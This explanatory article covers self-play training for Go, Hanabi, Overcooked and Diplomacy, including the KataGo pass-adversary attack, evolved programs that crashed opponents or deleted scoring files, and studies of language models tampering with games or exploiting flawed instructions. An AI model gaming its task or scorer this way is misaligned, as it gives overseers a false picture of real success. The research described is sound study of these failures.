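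This version of the rules automatically removes dead stones only from territory that its owner would keep even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row, and KataGo's territory in these games didn't qualify.

One of the researchers added on the forum that KataGo's network learns to imitate its search, which can detect the danger, so training should have taught the network not to pass. Another commenter replied that the network may have trained on too few such positions, and that search is meant to catch the network's mistakes.

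The researchers are right that KataGo lost the game it was set to play. But the attack is weak evidence about how KataGo plays in normal use, with far more than 32 visits per move. Tromp's page also offers an optional amendment that would have defeated the attack. Under it, the players may agree after two passes which stones to remove, and if they don't agree, the game ends only after four passes in a row. The adversary could refuse to agree, but KataGo could then resume play and capture the stray stones.

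Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside territory that is safe in the strict sense. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The patched program was about as strong as before, winning 46 percent of its games against the unpatched one.

But the patch created a new weakness. In a *seki*, opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so neither player should. The patched KataGo can't pass, so it eventually has to play there. In one such position, the ordinary KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version played on and lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these positions consistently.

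AlphaGo Zero also trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring but played its matches under Chinese rules. Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor in training because human scoring isn't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. The difference between the two rule sets shouldn't matter as long as the program captures dead stones before it passes.

### Wins through software faults

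The pass-adversary won within the written rules. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects cases in which programs succeeded through software faults instead. One comes from a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One student entered a neural network evolved by keeping and varying the versions that did best. Its move encoding let it select squares an enormous distance away.

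Evolved programs won many games by immediately playing a move on a distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The move was legal but useless for getting five in a row. Someone who saw only the table of results could not have distinguished these wins from wins earned by good play.

The same collection describes a video game, NERO, in which evolving robots were supposed to learn to walk around walls. A fault in the game's physics software let them wiggle straight up the walls instead. In another project, evolving programs earned points for matching target answers stored in files. One deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave perfect marks to it and all its rivals.

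*Winning at All Cost* (2025) reports that language models told to win at noughts and crosses sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that every model they tested exploited flaws in its instructions in most of the eight settings.

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo are much less able to win this way, because they can only choose from a list of legal moves. However, the noughts-and-crosses program could only name a square, and it still crashed its opponents by doing so.

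### When training games stop early

Even if the software has no bugs, the result a program learns from may not be decided by the rules of the game. Playing out hopeless games wastes computation, so AlphaGo Zero resigned when its search rated both the position and the best available move below a threshold. The recorded result of those games depended on the program's own evaluation. If the network wrongly rates some kind of position as lost, the program resigns there, records a loss and trains on it, which reinforces the error.

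To check whether it was resigning games it could have won, AlphaGo Zero played 10 percent of its training games to the end with resignation turned off. Silver and colleagues counted a *false positive* when the side that would have resigned could have won, and the program automatically adjusted the resignation threshold to keep these below 5 percent. Suppose that in 100 such games one side's rating falls below the threshold in 80, and that side still wins 6 of them. The false positive rate is then 7.5 percent, so the program has to lower the threshold.

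This check measures how the current program would have finished the game, which may differ from the position's true value. If a winning move exists but neither side finds it, the resignation counts as correct.

KataGo never resigns in its training games. Wu explains that when one side's estimated chance of winning stays below 5 percent for five turns, KataGo finishes the game with shorter searches and records fewer of the remaining positions for training. This takes only slightly more computation than resigning and gives less biased results. In 2.5 percent of positions, however, KataGo tries an alternative move, searches the new position and trains on the search's estimated chance of winning as if it were the result.

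Self-play games also need a length limit. AlphaGo Zero ended any game that reached 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and scored the position as it stood. Tromp-Taylor scoring gives a winner for any position, even in an unfinished game, so these games still produced a result, though further play might have changed it.

Under some rules KataGo supports, a game that keeps repeating positions ends with "no result" instead of a winner. KataGo's training games also end early once every point on the board is strictly safe for one side or the other. This shortcut doesn't rely on the program's judgement, because by then neither player could take anything from the other.

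### Why not reward points or captures?

Captured material is a poor substitute for the final result as a reward, although it changes more often than the result, which arrives only once per game. A chess player who gives up the queen to force mate has less material and wins. Training on a substitute can also produce high scores without the intended behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe a researcher who bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move.

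The margin of victory in Go is closer to the real aim, but rewarding it directly also causes trouble. Take three possible moves in a position where the program expects to win by 10 points:

| Move | Outcome | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Win by 0.5 | 100% | +0.5 |
| B | Win by 12.5 | 100% | +12.5 |
| C | 60%: win by 40.5; 40%: lose by 9.5 | 60% | +20.5 |

A program that maximises its average margin chooses C and loses two games in five. One that maximises its chance of winning avoids C but treats A and B as equal. This is why AlphaGo often gave away points it didn't need when it was far ahead.

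Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, model the chance of winning as

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}},$$

where $d$ is the expected final margin and $\beta$ is larger when that margin is more certain. With $\beta=1$, a mistake that turns a lead of 2.5 points into a deficit of 2.5 cuts the chance of winning from 92 to 8 percent. A mistake of the same size that cuts a lead from 15 points to 10 costs less than 0.005 percentage points. The network's errors are probably larger than that, so it can't reliably tell the better move from the worse one.

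The same problem can do real harm when a program is far behind. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) points to two moves in the game that AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol. Both were threats that Lee could easily answer, and such moves lose points or use up chances that might have helped later.

Morandin and colleagues' program, SAI, learns about margins from wins and losses alone. Winning after giving the opponent six extra points means winning by more than six. SAI therefore restarts some training games from the middle, changing White's bonus so that the network expects an even contest. The results show whether the network's expected margin was right. In a match, SAI can then choose moves as if the game were closer than it is. On a 9×9 board, it beat a professional-level player after giving away six extra points.

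KataGo adds a preference for larger scores to its main aim of winning. For a final margin $x$, its search tries to maximise

$$\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, $x_0$ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, $b$ is the width of the board, and $c$ sets the importance of the score. Wu used 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens far from $x_0$, so KataGo gains little by trying for a huge but unlikely margin.

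With $c=0.5$, the three moves in the example are worth 0.85, 1.04 and 0.29, so KataGo plays B. This preference didn't protect it from the pass-adversary, because its network already predicted an enormous win when it passed.

Wu added the preference mainly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. It can reduce KataGo's chances of winning. By the same formula, KataGo would still choose B over A, a certain win, if B carried an 8 percent risk of losing by half a point.

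## Why do programs trained by self-play fail with human partners?

Self-play can also train programs for cooperative games. The rules still give every finished game an exact score, which both partners receive. But these games often have many equilibria. A program that trains only with itself settles on one, and a partner it hasn't trained with may follow a different one.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two strangers. Each chooses one of ten levers without talking to the other. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. If they choose the same one, they get a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

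Both partners choosing the same lever is an equilibrium, whichever lever it is, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. In self-play, one program makes both choices, so it soon matches itself on one of the nine levers that pay 1 and earns a perfect training score. Chance determines which of the nine it learns to choose, so two programs from separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play never settles on it because it pays less in training.

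The program's choice of lever is a *convention*, an arbitrary habit that works only if all partners share it. As an easy first test, researchers use *cross-play*, which pairs programs from separate training runs. A program that can't play well with another program trained the same way is unlikely to do better with a person.

Real people might do better than 0.11 even without the odd lever. If the levers stood in a row, both players might choose the first. Hu and colleagues rule this out by giving the levers no labels or positions, but people bring many such habits to real games, and a program can't learn these habits from the rules.

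In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium the opponent follows, because a player's own equilibrium strategy still secures at least the value of the game. But in the lever game, where partners score only if they choose the same lever, a player who always chooses lever 3 gets nothing with a partner who always chooses lever 7.

A mistake by the other player also has different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program expects 3 points if the opponent makes the best reply, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it tries for 8 points, which requires the partner's best reply, and both players get 1 if the partner blunders.

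### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivered soup earns the pair 20 points. Both players can see everything. The five kitchens require different kinds of coordination. In one, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another, neither can make a soup alone.

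The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained networks to imitate them. They used one imitation as a practice partner for a new program and kept another for testing. Programs trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the test partner. The program that had practised with an imitation did much better with the test partner, although the imitations were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into things.

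Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one of three programs. The program that had practised with an imitated human scored higher than the self-play programs in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because people worked out how to get the self-play programs to cooperate. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, including many in which people mainly got in the program's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play is just short of statistical significance.

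In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the program waited for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play programs usually moved in only one direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar positions?

The lever game suggests that these programs had learned incompatible conventions. Carroll and colleagues considered a duller explanation, that an unfamiliar partner simply leads the program into positions it has never practised. They thought it unlikely, but later evidence supports it for much of the problem. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten programs per kitchen by ordinary self-play. They trained ten more in which self-play games started from positions that had come up when separately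 trained programs played together. Even then, each program only ever trained with itself, so no two programs could develop a shared convention:

| Kitchen | Self-play: with itself | Self-play: cross-play | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
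| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Counter Circuit, pairs of separately trained programs went from making about three soups a game to seven. Gessler and colleagues describe the gap between self-play and cross-play as nearly closed. That is true of Forced Coordination but generous for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remain. Still, lack of practice caused much of the failure that had looked like a clash of conventions.

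Programs that do well in cross-play can still fail with human partners. Separately trained programs lose almost nothing when paired with each other in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. But the programs that Carroll's team had put online stopped making progress in that kitchen when Gessler and colleagues left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. Cross-play doesn't test for this because programs trained in the same way would rarely leave plates lying about.

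Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination and built a harder one, OvercookedV2. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and the recipe can change and may be visible to only one of them. In some kitchens, a cook has to show the partner what to make by cooking it. In others, no fixed strategy works with a stranger, so the pair has to settle on a signal during the game. Training on more positions doesn't solve these tasks, and every method they tried did poorly on many of them.

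### Secret codes in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, conventions matter much more. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build five piles, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three wrongly played cards end the game.

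There are too few hints to describe every card, so good partners give each hint extra meaning. If both know that a player only points out green cards when they are safe to play, "green" also means "play this". Self-play is very good at inventing such codes, but they differ from one training run to the next. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that programs from separate runs scored only slightly more than zero together. Hu and colleagues later trained 12 programs with SAD, a stronger method. The programs averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, a hint about one colour meant "discard your first card" to one program and "play your second card" to the other.

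### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, makes such codes useless during training. It relies on the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling the game that change nothing important. In Hanabi, swapping all the red cards with all the blue ones leaves the same game. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ with the highest average score $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-play instead looks for the pair with the highest value of

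$$\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi}J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, $|\Phi|$ is how many there are, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's strategy after the relabelling $\phi$. This is the average score when the partner's side of the game is relabelled at random.

In the lever game, the relabelling shuffles the nine levers that have a reward of 1. If a program always chooses one of these, its partner's lever is now equally likely to be any of the nine, so the program's average reward is 1/9. The relabelling doesn't affect the remaining lever, because no other lever has a reward of 0.9. Choosing it still earns 0.9, so other-play learns to choose it.

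Hanabi's five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways. Other-play shuffles the colours independently for each side in every training game, so a code that depends on what "red" means stops working. When Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, the average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the programs to also predict which cards are playable raised the score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

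Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with the best other-play program and one with a strong self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Other-play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and the same on two. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The self-play program had scored 20.99 in cross-play with programs that differed from it only in their random starting weights, so its cross-play score was a very poor predictor of its score with people.

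Other-play removes only the codes that the relabelling disrupts. Numbers aren't interchangeable in Hanabi, because a 1 has to come before a 2, so a code based on numbers survives the relabelling. The code "any colour hint means play your fifth card", which one of the programs used, also survives.

### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), part of the same team tried to prevent arbitrary codes altogether. Their method trains a program to infer only the facts that its partner's past moves reveal, while still planning for sensible cooperation in later moves.

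In one example game, Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice moves first. She can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn the pair 1 point. Bob then either guesses, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess for 0.5. Programs trained by self-play learn a code such as "light on means dog" and earn 10. Half of the separate runs learn the opposite code, so partners from different runs earn 10 half the time and lose 10 the other half, for an average of zero.

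In off-belief learning, Bob treats Alice's move as random, so he learns nothing from a lit bulb and takes 0.5 points for declining to guess. If the barrier is gone, he can see the pet and guess correctly, which leaves 5 points after the deduction for removing the barrier. Alice therefore removes it. This works only because the players treat past moves as random but not future ones. If Alice also expected Bob to choose at random, removing the barrier would lose nearly 5 points on average, and she would end the game for 1 point instead.

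In general, the method values a player's situation as

$$\sum_h \Pr(h\mid o,\pi_0)\;S(h,\pi_1).$$

Here $o$ is everything the player has observed, and $\Pr(h\mid o,\pi_0)$ is the probability of the full history $h$ given $o$ if everyone had followed the strategy $\pi_0$ until now. $S(h,\pi_1)$ is the expected score if everyone follows the new strategy $\pi_1$ from here on. At level 1, $\pi_0$ is random play. At level 2, $\pi_0$ is the level 1 strategy, so a player can infer that a partner who gives a hint probably had a reason. Each higher level likewise uses the strategy from the level below as its $\pi_0$.

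Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given $\pi_0$ and a given amount of randomness in move choice, $\pi_1$ is unique. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same strategy, as they very nearly did in Hanabi. The last column shows results with a network that imitates players from an online game site:

| Training method | With itself | Cross-play | With the imitated human |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
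| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores about three points lower when paired with itself because it uses no codes, but it scores five points higher than other-play when paired with the imitated human. Other-play's 8.55 isn't comparable to the 15.75 it scored with real people, because teams that made three wrong plays scored zero in this test. In the games with real people, teams kept their points after three wrong plays, and 45 percent of other-play's games ended that way.

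For comparison, pairs of people on the site Hanab.live average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). That average is only a rough measure of how well people play, because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, as *The Hanabi Challenge* notes.

The method does not help in the lever game, because the partners choose at the same time and so have no earlier move to interpret.

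### What human teammates thought

A good score doesn't mean that people like the partner. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with the other-play program and three with SmartBot, whose rules a programmer had written. The players didn't know which was which. Siu and colleagues expected other-play to score higher and be more popular, because its training is meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

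Scores with other-play and SmartBot did not differ significantly, but people trusted SmartBot more, understood it better, and thought it was the better player. Experienced players were especially critical of other-play. Three people reached 24 points with other-play, one of them twice, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of the three had scored 70 points over three games with other-play and 35 with SmartBot.

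The complaints suggest why. One participant, whose hints the program had failed to act on, said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Experienced Hanabi players expect a hint to have certain consequences, and they usually agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards. Other-play, however, assumes that its partner has trained in the same way.

The study had only 29 participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference in the programs' scores, but it showed that scores don't measure everything people care about in a teammate. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed up with 241 people, comparing their opinions of the programs as teammates with measurements that need no human players, such as the programs' scores.

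### Training with varied partners

A program can learn to cope with many conventions instead of ruling them out. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 Overcooked programs separately by self-play. They saved each one at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end, which gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. Then they froze all 96 and trained a new program to score as well as possible with them. When two cooks meet in a narrow passage, some of these partners step left and others step right, so the new program has to adjust to what its partner does.

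The new program did much better for having also practised with half-trained and untrained partners. Paired with a program that imitated human play, it averaged 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for a version that had practised only with fully trained partners. With a partner that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online to each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of programs. Teams with the new program delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to every alternative, including one trained with an imitation of a human player. The new program also used the two pots almost equally, as people do. This is good evidence that human data isn't necessary in Overcooked. It is weaker evidence of how useful human data could be, because the imitation had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen.

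Practising with varied partners helps only if some of them play the way people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every partner trained on the score alone makes onion soup. When a person decides to cook tomatoes, a program trained with those partners ruins the person's soup. Adding more partners of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because using tomatoes wouldn't raise their score.

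In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had suggested another source of variety, training one program on arbitrary kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that a program trained by plain self-play across many kitchens could cooperate with people and with unfamiliar programs, even in kitchens it had never seen. A habit that suits only one kitchen is of little use across thousands, so the program has to learn something more general. The result undercuts the simple claim that self-play can't produce a good partner, because much of the early failure came from training on a single kitchen.

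### Tests with people in 2025 and 2026

Two studies from 2026 extend these ideas. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trains programs with both varied kitchens and varied partners. It tested six kinds of program with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where coordination is hardest for self-play. The programs trained with both kinds of variety did better than the alternatives. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also trains with varied, imperfect partners, and measures how often the program and the person collide as well as how much they score. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores with other programs, which the study attributes to differences in how well participants knew Overcooked.

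Tests with people are slow and expensive, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides stand-ins for human Hanabi players, built from a large collection of human games. It scores programs on how well they play with these stand-ins, which still need checking against real people. The challenge's organisers see a particular need for methods that make good use of a small amount of human data.

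In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models such as GPT-6 Astra write programs that play Hanabi, OvercookedV2 and Yokai. In some of the Hanabi tests, the models follow H-group, a set of conventions written down by human players. In others, they have to choose and interpret hints without written conventions. Language models learn from human writing, so they may know some human habits before they play a game, unlike a program that starts from random play. The success of the programs they write would therefore not show that self-play alone can discover what people do.

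### Allies and rivals in Diplomacy

In many games, players are partly partners and partly rivals. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. All seven write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An attack usually needs support from another unit, often an ally's, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy. Either could attack while the other supports, and the two plans are equally good, but if both attack or both support, nothing happens. As in the lever game, the allies succeed only if they choose the same plan.

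Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, studied the version without negotiation ("no-press"). Their program, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. They first trained it on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. It played 26 games against top human players of that variant, who could practise against it first, and scored 78 percent after a correction for luck. (Even there it was far from unbeatable. A program trained only to exploit DORA beat it in about 90 percent of games.)

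They then trained DORA on the full game and had one program play against six copies of another. If a game ends in a draw, each player's share is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everybody's squares, so players with 17, 10 and 7 centres get 66, 23 and 11 percent. Seven equal players would average 14.3 percent each. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks ahead:

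| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

One DORA did slightly worse than average among six players with human-like habits, while one SearchBot did very badly among six DORAs. A DORA from one training run also did badly among DORAs from another. Strength alone can't easily explain these results, since each program does badly as the outsider. They make sense if each training run develops its own habits about who supports whom and where.

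The program that started from human games used almost the same learning method as DORA, so most of the difference in their results came from the starting point. The program did best when Bakhtin and colleagues stopped training early and never updated the network that proposes moves, which had learned from human games.

DORA had some success against human-like players. It scored 22.8 percent against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that only imitates people, though SearchBot scored 49.4 percent against the same opponents. These seven-player tests involved only programs, so they are indirect evidence about people. Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player poker without human data, but alliances matter little in poker.

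### Staying close to human play

Imitating people isn't enough to play well, because the program copies their mistakes. DipNet scored 0.8 percent among six SearchBots. Later Diplomacy programs combined imitation with self-play by putting a price on unusual moves. They choose a strategy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\tau),$$

where $u(a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$ and $\tau$ is a network's prediction of what a person would play. The formula resembles the one behind Ataraxos, the Stratego program, except that the pull is towards human play instead of random play. The best strategy gives each move a probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$.

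Suppose people choose plan A 80 percent of the time and plan B 20 percent, and the program estimates that B is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda=1$, it plays B 22 percent of the time, hardly more than people do. With $\lambda=0.1$ it plays B 40 percent of the time, and with $\lambda=0.01$ almost always. With a moderate $\lambda$, the program avoids clear blunders because their estimated value is much lower, but it favors the plan people prefer when two plans are about equally good, which is when matching a partner matters most.

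*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) applies this pull towards human play both in training and when the program looks ahead during a game. Meta introduced Cicero the same year to play the full game, in which it negotiates with the other players through written messages. Cicero predicts their moves from the board and the conversation, and uses the same kind of penalty to keep its own plans close to what a person might do. This matters even more for Cicero than for programs that don't negotiate, because an ally has to understand a proposal before agreeing to it. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average.
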